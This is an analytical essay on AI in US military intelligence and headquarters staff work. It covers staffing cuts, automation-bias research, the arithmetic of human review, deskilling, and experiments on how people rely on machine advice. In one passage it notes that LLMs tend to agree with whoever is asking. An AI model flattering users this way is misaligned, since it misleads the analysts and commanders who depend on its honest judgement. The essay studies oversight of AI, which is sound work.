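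Leaders may also have cut more deeply because they expected AI to fill the gaps. Their public reasons do not support this, but officials who distrust an office can shrink it without mentioning software. Mike Casey, a former head of ODNI's counterintelligence office, saw no such plan. "They haven't really rethought the things it does, they've just fired people," he told Lillis, Holmes and colleagues (2026), in *Trump’s new intelligence chief takes over an office in turmoil*. Casey once worked for the Democrats on the Senate Intelligence Committee, which might be a reason to discount his view. However, Clayton's recent efforts to bring staff back support it, since a director would have little reason to ask for them if software were doing their work.

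The cuts at ODNI, the NSA and the CIA are therefore poor evidence that machines have replaced analysts. But they may increase reliance on machines, since an office that has lost a tenth of its staff but has the same deadlines will rely on whatever tools it has.

### The missing figures

Headcount by occupation would help most, especially if an agency also recorded when each office received its software. Suppose two offices of imagery analysts do similar work, and one gets detection software a year before the other. If the office with the software loses ten posts that year and the other loses nine, the software probably explains about one of the ten losses. If the other office loses none, replacement is the most likely explanation for all ten.

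The agency would also need to know how many reports each office produced and how many contained errors, because a smaller office may be doing less work or doing it worse. It would have to count contractors as well, because some of the work moves to them.

The number of authorised posts, such as the nine in a division's plans cell, is the best measure of whether analysts in an army intelligence section have been replaced. A vacancy may only mean that the army could not fill the post. The 18th Airborne Corps's comparison of 20 people with 2,000 was about the performance of a targeting cell and does not record any cut in authorised posts.

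Outsiders cannot run this test on the largest agencies, whose workforce figures are classified to stop adversaries from working out how staff are assigned. That is a reasonable ground for withholding the figures from the public, but not from members of Congress, who have already obtained staffing data on ODNI and could ask for numbers by occupation. Figures from an ally would also help. If a government that was not shrinking its whole civil service cut analyst posts soon after buying the software, there would be fewer other explanations for the cuts than there are in the United States.

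Entry-level posts are even harder to track. The Defense Department hired 32,330 civilians in 2025 and lost 116,089, according to GAO. Much of this imbalance came from a general restriction on hiring, although it allowed exemptions for national security posts. Such a restriction limits entry-level hiring whether or not a machine can do the work.

GAO also counted almost 6,700 people across the government who lost their jobs during a probationary period, but the data do not separate new recruits from newly promoted managers. The CIA has responded to concerns about its losses by citing its largest intake in twenty years. According to MDZ, these were operations officers, whose job is to recruit spies, so the intake does not show whether the agency is still hiring young analysts.

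### What agencies want analysts to do

Almost all agency leaders say that AI will help analysts, not replace them. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, gave the most detailed version of this claim in an April 2026 speech, covered in Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). He said that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts." The agency plans to build AI "coworkers" into its analysts' software, where they will flag trends, draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's standards for analysis.

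That promise is hard to reconcile with having a machine draft key judgements, the short conclusions that readers turn to first. For the armoured brigade, the key judgement would be that a crossing within three days is likely. Most of the thinking goes into choosing "likely" over "very likely", or three days over a week. An analyst who starts from a machine's wording can still change it, but she has to notice that it needs changing. If another tool then checks her draft against the agency's standards, a reviewer may assume that somebody has examined the judgement when the tool has checked only its form.

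Ellis also expects the CIA to treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner" within a decade, with officers managing teams of AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of tasks towards a goal. Analysts would become supervisors, but today's supervisors mostly learned to judge drafts by writing them, and it is unclear how their successors would learn. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026), John Ratcliffe, the agency's director, predicts that more officers will have to be as comfortable with code as with handling human sources, though he insists that "only people can decide which path to follow".

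The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which studies foreign armed forces, makes a more modest case. Its chief AI officer, Major General Robert Kinney, describes commercial tools that take over time-consuming administrative work, an internal chatbot called ChatDIA, and compulsory basic training in AI. The summary of his interview in the U.S. Army War College's *Modernizing the DIA with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents these measures as an alternative to replacing analysts. GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China* reports that the agency's director, Lieutenant General James Adams, told a conference he also wants machines to do rote tasks so that analysts can concentrate on analysis. At the same conference, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that a model cannot replace an analyst's "creative thought process".

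These officials have good reason to reassure their workforce, particularly at the NSA, which had just lost one person in twenty. Their statements are evidence of policy, which budgets can change. But William Adkins of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, said his agency does not have enough people to go through its data, which is a practical reason to believe them. Software that fills such a gap does work that nobody was doing. It may still reduce future employment, because an agency that can process twice as many images with the same staff has less reason to ask for more posts, and staffing records would not list those posts as cuts.

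NGA has gone furthest in changing whom it hires. Rear Admiral Michael Baker, its associate operations director, said in June 2026 that every new recruit must prove some ability in AI and data management, and that all existing staff must train in both. He did not say how demanding the test is. The rule makes sense if it produces analysts who understand how a detection model fails, but a recruit can be good at prompting a chatbot and still be poor at reading a radar image. Baker told Defense One that he uses an AI agent and hopes it will one day help to train him. One of the agency's personnel managers has voiced fears that staff will lose their skills.

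### Pentagon staff work has changed less than the tools

Headquarters staffs are a useful comparison because so much of their output is text that LLMs produce easily. Samuel Canter has worked as an action officer, handling the daily paperwork of government, in the White House, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. In *Automating the Action Officer* (2026), he writes that action officers at the Pentagon do essentially the same job as their predecessors in 1996 or 1956. They make charts, write papers, give briefings and coordinate between offices.

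Canter divides the job into five stages: a requirement arrives, an agency assigns it, someone analyses the problem, the analysis becomes a paper or briefing, and someone sees the decision through. He thinks software that could help at these stages already exists, but agencies lack shared ideas about where to use it. He warns that automating too little would leave agencies slow, while automating too much would weaken their staff's critical thinking and blur who is accountable. He also warns against automating unevenly, because teams that depend on each other would work at very different speeds.

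This is one officer's account, and he wants more automation, which gives him some reason to describe current practice as backward. His account also seems to conflict with that of the Pentagon official who forbids staff to submit anything they have not run through AI. Both accounts can be true if many people now use a chatbot to do the same job as before. An action officer who now drafts a paper in one hour instead of four may spend the three hours saved coordinating it with twelve offices, in which case no post is cut.

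### The case for smaller staffs

Some researchers think staff posts should be cut. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a CSIS report by Jensen and Strohmeyer, argues that American military staffs still follow a model from Napoleon's time and are too slow for modern war. In a Defense One article, *AI is about to reshape command structures* (2025), Benjamin Jensen argues that headquarters grew as war spread to air, space and information, each of which brought more information to handle and more decisions to make. He says each added officer now contributes less and creates more coordination work. Arithmetic supports the point about coordination, since doubling a cell from nine people to eighteen raises the number of pairs who may need to talk to each other from 36 to 153.

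Jensen proposes that AI agents take over routine staff tasks so that a headquarters needs fewer people. A smaller command post would also be harder to destroy, an advantage because the report predicts that China will attack American decision networks with cyber, electronic and long-range weapons. Jensen and Strohmeyer compare three designs for an AI-enabled staff and conclude that smaller staffs produce better options more quickly than large ones. The Pentagon's AI office paid for the work, and Strohmeyer is a director at Scale AI, a company that sells AI to the armed forces. Their argument may still be right, but an independent trial would be stronger evidence.

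Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, reply with experience from wargames at the US Army War College. They found that LLMs could not calculate reliably, reason properly about geography or remember long exchanges. An agent built on such a model would have to do all three many times in a row without supervision, so they see no basis yet for reorganising staffs around agents. In a July 2025 game, Donovan, a Scale AI product running OpenAI's GPT-4o, gave one team a plan that ignored resource limits. The players realised this half an hour into the game, and even then one of them objected that "the machine said it was okay".

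Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and GPT-4o is an old model, so its trouble with arithmetic and maps may not carry over to the systems an army would buy today. The team member's reaction is less likely to become outdated. Compared with a staff of ten, a staff of forty has more people who might notice that a plan needs more fuel than the division has, and more who might be willing to contradict the machine.

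Jensen and Strohmeyer accept that people must verify the machines' recommendations and take control if the networks fail. This is the hardest part of their proposal to reconcile with a small headquarters. If enemy jamming cuts off the agents, ten officers must do work that forty people used to do, using methods they have had little reason to practise. An army could keep a reserve of trained staff elsewhere or rehearse regularly without the software. Either would reduce the saving in staff, and the reserve would have to reach the headquarters during the attack.

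## Theory: why people may over-rely on machine analysis, and when a human check helps

Jensen and Strohmeyer recommend smaller headquarters, where a few officers would supervise machines that do the work of many. Psychologists have studied this arrangement for decades, mostly in factories and cockpits, and have found that supervising a machine can be harder than doing the job by hand.

### Supervising a machine

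In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described the problem in industrial plants. Designers often regard the human operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can. They then leave the operator to do the tasks they could not automate, watch the machine, and take over if it fails.

People are bad at monitoring a display when very little happens on it. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not do this effectively for more than about half an hour. A classic remedy is to make operators write down readings, but people can copy a number without noticing what it is. Similarly, an analyst who has to click "confirm" on hundreds of machine labels may do so without noticing what the labels are.

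Taking over from a machine is difficult too. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who has only been monitoring the plant lacks that feel, and has to act on very little information after something has gone wrong. Analysts would be in this position if jamming cut off their software. They would remember what the last machine summary concluded about the brigade in the woods, but know less about the reports behind it.

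Bainbridge also argues that if engineers install a computer because human judgement is not good enough, a human operator cannot reliably judge which of its decisions to accept. The operator can only ask whether a decision looks acceptable, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task".

In intelligence work, an analyst can often check a conclusion by opening the handful of reports it rests on, and she may know that one of the sources has exaggerated before. To do this, she needs software that shows which reports it used, and time to read them. If a tool has drawn its conclusion from 25,000 spot reports taken together, she can only judge whether the answer looks right, which is unreliable because LLMs write wrong answers as fluently as correct ones.

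How much supervision a tool needs depends on what it does. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a design standard from the American aviation regulator, defines automation as a device independently doing something a person used to do. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, treat it as a matter of degree. In their model, a designer can automate each of four functions to a different level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Their ten-step scale for decisions starts with a computer that offers no help. Higher up, the computer narrows the choice to a few options, and higher still it acts unless a person vetoes the action in time. At the top, it decides and acts while ignoring the person.

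In these terms, data fusion automates much of the acquiring and some of the analysing, and a tool that ranks courses of action automates part of the selecting. A commander can make the final decision himself and still depend on automation for everything he knows about the enemy.

Slides published by NASA build on this framework, arguing that a higher degree of automation helps more when it works but does more harm when it fails, because people have lost track of the situation. The slides suggest that transparency could reduce the harm without losing the benefit, but they label this possibility "free lunch?", with a question mark. The doubt is reasonable, because explaining what the software is doing also gives a busy analyst more to read.

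### How a good record lowers people's guard

Automation bias leads to errors of omission as well as commission. Reviewers will find omissions harder to catch because they normally see only what the machine has flagged. An analyst can recheck a farm trailer that the software has labelled a bridge-layer, but nothing prompts her to look for a real bridge-layer that the software has missed.

Researchers often use the word "complacency" for a drop in attention that leads to omissions. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues separate it from automation bias by examining the first failure of a machine that has repeatedly been right, when it gives either wrong advice or none. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, offers a single explanation for both, based on attention. It finds that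 complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. This is partly reasonable, because the automated task is the one that usually goes well without the analyst's attention.

A steadily accurate machine may get less scrutiny than an erratic one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with tools that were consistently highly accurate than with tools whose accuracy varied. Less accurate software is not necessarily safer, even if people check it more closely. If a tool makes 10 errors in 1,000 and nobody checks it, 10 get through. If a tool makes 50 and reviewers catch four in five, 10 still get through, and the army also has to pay the reviewers. The danger is that after a long period of high accuracy, conditions change and the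 software gets worse, for example because the enemy has started using decoys. Analysts who stopped looking closely months ago are then slow to notice.

*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* uses artificial neural networks to simulate how people behave when a machine does part of their work. The simulation reproduces the effect of variable reliability and the finding that people monitor better if the system hands control back to them from time to time. Experimenters had already established both effects, so the simulation adds little evidence, but it suggests that they could have a common cause. An intelligence section could try handing work back to its analysts from time to time, much as Bainbridge suggested that plant operators take manual control for a short period in every shift.

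Kahn and colleagues argue that officers may be especially prone to automation bias. The pace of an automated battlefield may push them to delegate decisions even to tools they know to be fallible, and the average officer may lack the technical knowledge to understand the risks. However, Bainbridge quotes a contrary observation that operators let the computer do most of the work when loads were light but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. Haste might therefore produce algorithm aversion in some people and deference in others.

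LLMs add a difficulty that plant operators did not have. People usually assume that a colleague who can translate a difficult intercept can also count trucks. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes AI capabilities as "jagged". Leading systems could answer expert-level questions in mathematics, yet struggled to count objects in an image, reason about physical space and recover from basic errors in long tasks. Developers may have fixed some of these weaknesses since the report appeared in February. As long as performance remains uneven, though, an analyst's good experience with a tool on one task is a poor guide to how far she should trust it on another.

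### What a review is worth

Much depends on the reviewers' attention. In an illustrative example, software nominates 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong. Human reviewers reject some of the wrong targets, but also 10% of the correct ones.

| Review | Wrong targets approved | Good targets approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 950 | 5.0% |
| Careful: catches 80% of errors | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |
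| Hasty: catches 30% of errors | 35 | 855 | 3.9% |
| Random: rejects one nomination in ten | 45 | 855 | 5.0% |

A reviewer who rejects nominations at random appears to be checking them but does not improve the list. A check improves the list only if it rejects wrong nominations at a higher rate than good ones.

A reviewer who checks 80 nominations an hour has 45 seconds for each and needs 12.5 hours to get through all 1,000. At 30 an hour, she has two minutes for each and needs about 33 hours. Only a test can establish how far the catch rate falls between two minutes and 45 seconds, and the answer will probably differ between a tank in an open field and a van in a town.

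Even a hasty check may be worth having. In the example, it stops 15 errors but also rejects 95 good targets, so it is worthwhile if a wrong strike is more than about six times as bad as a missed opportunity. Most people would say that killing a family by mistake is far more than six times as bad. In warning intelligence, though, wrongly rejecting a report may be worse than accepting a false one. A reviewer who rejects a true report that the brigade is moving could do more harm than ten false alarms.

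As the software improves, a smaller share of the reviewers' objections will be correct. If 50 nominations on the list are wrong, the careful reviewers reject 135 and are right about 40 of them, or 30%. If only 10 are wrong, the same reviewers reject 107 and are right about 8, or 7%. A commander who sees that more than nine in ten objections are mistaken may well press the reviewers to object less, and they may come to agree with him.

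### Two reviewers, one fused picture

A second reviewer could catch errors that the first misses. If each reviewer misses 20% of errors and they work independently, together they miss 20% of 20%, or 4%, so 2 of the 50 errors would get through instead of 10. But if either reviewer can reject a nomination, together they will also reject 19% of the good ones.

The calculation works only if one reviewer's misses are unrelated to the other's. Suppose the fusion software has attached an intercept to the wrong vehicle. Both reviewers see a truck that appears to be talking to an enemy headquarters, and both approve it. If they miss exactly the same errors, the pair still misses 20%, the same as one reviewer alone. Most real cases probably lie in between. If half of each reviewer's misses come from faults in the shared picture that nobody looking at it could detect, the pair will miss about 11%, and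 adding more reviewers cannot bring that figure below 10%.

New evidence is more useful here than another reviewer. An officer who orders another drone pass, or calls the linguist who heard the intercept, gets information that does not depend on the fusion software. Similarly, five signatures from the chain of command on a strike request amount to little more than one check if all five officers read the same screen.

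### The option that is not on the list

An officer who approves targets can sometimes learn from the damage assessment whether she was right. Officers who approve plans seldom find out, because nobody sees how the rejected plans would have gone and the chosen one may succeed through luck. An agency could plant known errors among target nominations to measure how many its reviewers catch. Doing the same for plans would be hard, because people can disagree about whether a plan is wrong even after the battle.

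Plans also combine many assumptions. Suppose a plan depends on ten independent assumptions, each 95% likely to hold. A reviewer who checks them one at a time will find each one reasonable, yet the chance that all ten hold is only about 60%.

Now suppose the software offers the general three ways of holding the river. They differ in timing, in the position of the reserve and in the location of the main fight, but all three assume that the enemy has only one set of bridging equipment. If there is a 30% chance that this assumption is wrong, and each plan fails if it is, there is a 30% chance that all three fail together. If each plan depended on an independent assumption with the same chance of being wrong, the chance of all three failing would be under 3%. The general cannot tell which situation he is in by comparing the plans' scores, because a shared assumption that is wrong would inflate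 all three.

A missing option is harder still to detect. Suppose the software scores its three plans at 55, 60 and 65, but withdrawing to higher ground would have scored 80. Even if the general picks the best plan on the list, it scores 15 points less than withdrawing. On the ten-step scale, this problem begins as soon as a computer narrows the choice to a few options, well below the levels at which it acts on its own. Somebody has to think of withdrawing independently, which is easier before seeing the list than after.

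Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, describe a political version of this worry, which they call "delegated infopolitik". A system can contain political and ethical choices that its designers made and commanders cannot see. For example, a developer might have to decide how many hours of delay the software should accept to avoid one expected civilian death. If the number is low, slower plans that protect civilians may never reach the software's top three, although a minister might have preferred one.

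### Fewer juniors now, fewer reviewers later

All these calculations need reviewers who can recognise an error. Bainbridge argues that this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback. People who learn it in a classroom without practical exercises will probably understand and remember little of it. The knowledge also fades without use, so a once-experienced operator may have lost it after years of monitoring. In 1983 some people already worried that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

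If intelligence agencies are heading the same way, they may not notice for years. Suppose an agency has 100 competent reviewers. One in ten leaves each year, and ten juniors who joined eight years earlier take their places. The agency then halves its junior intake because software does the beginners' work. For eight years it still has 100 reviewers. After that, only five juniors a year are ready for promotion. Five years later about 80 reviewers remain, and the number is still falling towards 50. If the agency restored its old intake at that point, it would see no effect for another eight years. These numbers are illustrative too, and they ignore the possibility that the remaining juniors learn less because they draft less.

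Brittain-Hale and Soldaat extend the argument to commanders. They use Clausewitz's term *coup d'œil* for the ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and see what matters in it. Officers develop this ability through education, experience and repeated independent judgement, so an officer who habitually accepts machine recommendations gets less of the practice she needs to become a good general. This is a prediction, because no army has yet trained a generation of generals with these tools.

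The weakest premise in the deskilling argument is that people must do a job to learn to check it. Software might train beginners faster than the old work did, by taking them through hundreds of past cases with known outcomes. Bainbridge recommended simulators for similar reasons, but noted that unforeseen faults can't be simulated. She also thought that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, might require the greatest investment in training. An agency that bought its software to save money may not have budgeted for this training.

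### Many staffs, one model

The problem of the two reviewers recurs on a larger scale when many headquarters use the same model. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat call this "algorithmic monoculture" and argue that it reduces the diversity of thinking that armed forces need to recognise novelty, deception and surprise. Suppose each of ten staffs has a 10% chance of being fooled by a feint. The chance that all ten are fooled is one in ten billion if they judge independently, but 10% if they all accept the output of one shared model with the same error rate. An enemy who can test deceptions on a commercial version of the model might find one that fools every headquarters at once.

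In real staffs, people's judgements are far from independent. Officers attend the same colleges and read each other's reports, and in 2002, before LLMs existed, American intelligence agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. A shared model would make judgements more correlated, but how much more is unknown.

Even so, an agency should be careful about reducing the differences between its analysts. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that the profession Bainbridge helped to shape tends to treat variation in human performance as a liability, when it is indispensable. An analyst who reads the fuel trucks differently from all her colleagues will usually be wrong, but she may be the only one who notices when the enemy does something new.

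### The case for machine analysis

A fair comparison is between machines and real analysts, who are overloaded and short of sleep. A brigade's intelligence section cannot read 25,000 spot reports in ten days, so without software most of them would go unread. If the staff could open only one report in ten, a tool that missed 10% of the important ones would be a great improvement.

If software takes over the gathering, analysts also get more time to think. Drew Cukor recalls that people once spent 97% of their time collecting data, which suggests the gain might be large. Bainbridge herself cites evidence of this kind of benefit. In one study, pilots reported more planning during aircraft emergencies when the autopilot was on, apparently because it freed them to think about other things. But they reported planning in less depth in abnormal environmental conditions, presumably because the autopilot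 was dealing with those. In another study, people controlled a single thing better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in the complex setting of a cockpit simulator. Wartime intelligence sections are more like the cockpit, so this result favours using the software.

Human analysts have biases too. They become attached to their first hypothesis, assume that an adversary thinks as they do, and hesitate to contradict a general. An LLM has no career to protect and can draft the case for three rival explanations in a minute. It will have biases from its training, and LLMs tend to agree with whoever is asking. But an agency can run the model a thousand times on the same evidence, changing one detail each time, to see which details change the answer. It couldn't do this with a human analyst, who would remember the earlier attempts.

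A group of practitioners who build intelligence programmes make the most ambitious argument, in The Cipher Brief. They point out that a finished assessment leaves out most of the analyst's work, such as the rival hypotheses, the doubts about sources and the weight given to each report. They propose that analysts use AI to record these judgements as structured data while forming them. Models would then update forecasts as new reports arrived, while analysts chose the questions, examined the sources and set the weights. A decision-maker could ask a chatbot for the analysts' latest view at any time, and search the record to see how they reached it.

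Such a record would also let agencies score their forecasts. The practitioners suggest the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Lower scores are better. An analyst who gives the river crossing an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who says 50% every time always scores 0.25, so an analyst with a higher average is doing worse than someone who expresses no view either way. The record has to preserve each forecast as the analyst originally made it, so that nobody can adjust it in hindsight. The practitioners concede that their system does not in itself make analysts more accurate. It lets an agency measure accuracy and trace a wrong judgement to the weighting that caused it.

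This proposal answers several of the worries above. If planning staffs kept similar records, the general could look up the rejected options and see which assumption all three plans shared. But agencies could have scored their forecasts long before LLMs, since Glenn Brier published his method for scoring weather forecasts in 1950, so a lack of technology may not be what stopped them. A minister with half an hour will also get through even less of a complete record than of a two-page assessment, so someone must audit it for him, and that person needs the skills that deskilling would erode. And if an LLM supplied the judgement, the reasons it writes down may not be the ones that produced the answer.

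### Which premises need testing

The review arithmetic is correct whatever numbers go into it, but those numbers have to come from experiments. Researchers can measure how many errors analysts catch in a 45-second review, and whether they catch fewer after months of good performance by the machine. They can also give two reviewers drafts with the same planted errors and count how often both miss the same one. It would take many years to find out whether beginners can learn to judge drafts without having written any themselves.

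The missing-option problem differs in being partly a matter of logic, since no leader can choose a plan that nobody has shown him. How often software leaves out the best plan, and whether human staffs do so less often, are empirical questions.

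## Experiments on reliance on machine advice and on loss of skill

Kahn and colleagues describe their study at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, as the first direct experiment on automation bias in a military population. It took place in May 2025 with 236 cadets. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. To make the groups similar, they kept only members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

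### The West Point experiment

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or to an adversary, going by the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practised five times with feedback, then classified ten more aircraft that they could not see clearly, with ten or seven seconds for each picture.

After answering, participants usually received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and a short text described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers decided at random whether the advice would be right, so it was right about half the time, whoever gave it.

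To measure automation bias, they counted only AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Participant followed wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Adjusted rate among trials with wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Participant "rejected" correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

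The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the trials counted, including those in which the AI was right. The adjusted rates come from a statistical model that uses only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. On either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The adjusted rate is more useful to a commander who wants to know what happens when the AI is wrong. By that measure, cadets followed wrong advice about one time in twelve.

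The 44% should be treated with more caution. The totals of 516 and 1,592 match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the participant. The figure therefore probably includes cadets who were right, received correct advice and had no reason to change their answer. About half the advice was correct, so 229 "rejections" would be nearly nine in ten of the trials with correct advice, which is hard to believe as a measure of distrust. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. They conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups, but I don't think these counts support that.

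Participants chose between two answers, so guessing would get about half right. The public's practice score was 52%, and the cadets' was 77%. If both groups were about as accurate in the easier rounds as in practice, wrong AI advice persuaded cadets to abandon roughly one in ten of their correct answers, and the public roughly one in three. These estimates are rough because the time limit probably made people less accurate. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to take advice from a well-tested algorithm, so some of what was classed as automation bias among the public may have been sensible.

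Skill at the task does not seem to explain the whole difference, since the cadets still did better after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may be responsible, but say they cannot prove it. West Point also selects its students, and those who took part were the 45% who answered an emailed request. Chatbots came into wide use between the two surveys, though the researchers reply that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. A new public sample from 2025 would have shown whether the time between the surveys affected the comparison.

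Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the text described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of the time, compared with 4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference to them. The matched public sample hardly responded to the description of testing. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and giving more weight to a tested system is sensible. In this experiment, though, the adviser described as tested was no more accurate than the untested one, so the cadets were trusting the description. NGA's claim that its imagery models perform at least as well as people could have a similar effect on analysts.

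The experiment also differs greatly from the decisions a general or a minister makes. The cadets were about 22 years old, and the picture contained the evidence they needed to check the advice, whereas a general choosing between three ways of holding a river has no such picture. The harder rounds, which hid one of the three features completely, were more like intelligence work, but the researchers left them out of the accuracy analysis because nobody could have verified the advice. They also could not measure errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to change their answers. We therefore cannot tell from the study how often an analyst would overlook a bridge-layer that the software had failed to mark.

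### Does knowing about AI help?

The aircraft task comes from Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a study of 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, people who know a little to overrate it, and people who know a lot to rely on it about as much as they should. To test this, they gave each person a score based on quiz questions, familiarity with AI and experience of using it.

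People with the lowest scores had a 20% chance of changing their answer after receiving AI advice. The chance rose to 25% for people with intermediate scores, then fell to 16% for those with the highest. This is the predicted shape, but the study counted every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so correcting a mistake counted the same as abandoning a correct answer. The curve therefore measures how willing people were to act on machine advice, and only indirectly how biased they were.

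A supplementary analysis comes closer to measuring good use of advice. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that replaced a wrong answer with a right one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. Knowledge of AI may therefore help people choose which advice to accept. However, few people scored near the top of the AI background scale. Three-quarters of the scores were below about 0.31 out of 1, and only 25 people answered both quiz questions completely correctly.

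If the curve is right, a short compulsory course on AI, such as the Defense Intelligence Agency's basic training, could make some staff more credulous by moving them from ignorance to the peak of the curve. The West Point cadets knew much more about AI than the matched public, and Kahn and colleagues argue that this puts them further along the curve, where trust is better calibrated. But in their statistical model, AI background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. Practice in making decisions under pressure, or some other difference, may have protected the cadets.

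### Wrong advice to experts

Experiments with doctors can show how experienced professionals react to wrong advice on a task they do every day. In one by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 40 sets of mammograms, 12 of which carried a deliberately wrong AI rating of how suspicious the image looked. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that wrong advice reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers. Very experienced readers were less affected, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

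The cadets seem to have resisted wrong advice far better than these radiologists, possibly because the cadets had to give their own answer first, whereas the radiologists' cases came with the machine's rating. The tasks also differ too much for a direct comparison, since rating how suspicious a mammogram looks leaves more room for doubt than recognising the shape of a wing.

*Source-Dependent Deference* also describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which doctors received advice written entirely by people, though the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made the doctors less accurate under either label. The cadets were likewise indifferent to whether their adviser was an AI or a person. This suggests that some of what looks like automation bias is a general readiness to defer to advice. A general who relies on a human analyst can make the same error,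 but a human analyst does not advise every headquarters at once, as an AI system could.

A medical trial also shows how much the measured rate of harm depends on the denominator. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 readings that pathologists made with the help of AI. The model was wrong in 120 of them, and in 12 cases the researchers judged that a pathologist had done harm by adopting its error. That is 0.2% of all readings but 10% of those in which the model was wrong. The overall rate was low because the model was usually right. If a tool misread enemy intentions 30% of the time and those errors misled its users at the same 10% rate, it would spoil 3% of all assessments, about thirteen times the share in the trial.

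Time pressure may affect the size of errors more than their number. In another pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), automation bias occurred in about 7% of cases, and a time limit did not make it more frequent, though with so few cases of bias the experiment may have missed an effect. But pathologists under time pressure seemed to stay closer to the AI's wrong estimates, which could make their errors larger. For an analyst estimating how many tanks are in a wood, larger errors could matter as much as more frequent ones.

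### Testing the remedies

Asking people to decide before they see the machine's advice is a safeguard that is easy to adopt. Every West Point participant did this, so the experiment cannot show whether it helped. The best recent test is a 2026 randomised trial of medical diagnosis by Everett and colleagues. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on medical advice from LLMs, reports that AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second. An agency could therefore probably have its analysts write down a view first without losing the benefit of the software. The result does not show which order helps people catch more of the machine's errors.

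People who decide first may also become committed to their answer and defend it against good advice. In the Everett trial, doctors working with AI did not reliably do better than the AI alone, and *AI Consilium* describes two earlier trials of GPT-4 with a similar pattern. In one of those, access to the model did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. Perhaps the doctors rejected some correct advice or didn't know how to ask for it. A commander who adds a human reviewer to a good system therefore cannot assume that the pair will do better than the system alone.

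Explaining an AI's reasoning often fails to prevent over-reliance. Jabbour and colleagues found that doctors made less accurate diagnoses when given systematically biased AI recommendations. Visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which favours designs that make people think critically and verify the output independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

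Citations are the explanation an intelligence analyst would most often get from an LLM. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that the accuracy of 46 doctors rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with an LLM's help. When the model's answer carried a citation that supported it, doctors who had been wrong accepted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% without such a citation. But doctors who had been right resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time with such a citation, compared with 92% without one.

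Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right when it and the doctor disagree. Suppose they disagree 100 times and one of them is right each time. If the model is right in 80 of these cases, the doctor will reach the right answer about 46 times without supporting citations and 69 times with them. If the model is right in only 40, the doctor will be right about 69 times without citations and 52 times with them. On these figures, citations help only if the model is right in more than about 57% of disagreements. The calculation assumes that the citations caused the change, but the researchers compared answers whose citations doctors had judged supportive with other answers, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

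A model that interprets an armoured brigade's movements correctly 60% of the time may well be right in fewer than 57% of its disagreements with a good analyst. In that case, citations could make the analyst's judgements worse, even if every citation is real. A citation to an intercept shows that the intercept exists, but the analyst still has to decide whether it supports the conclusion.

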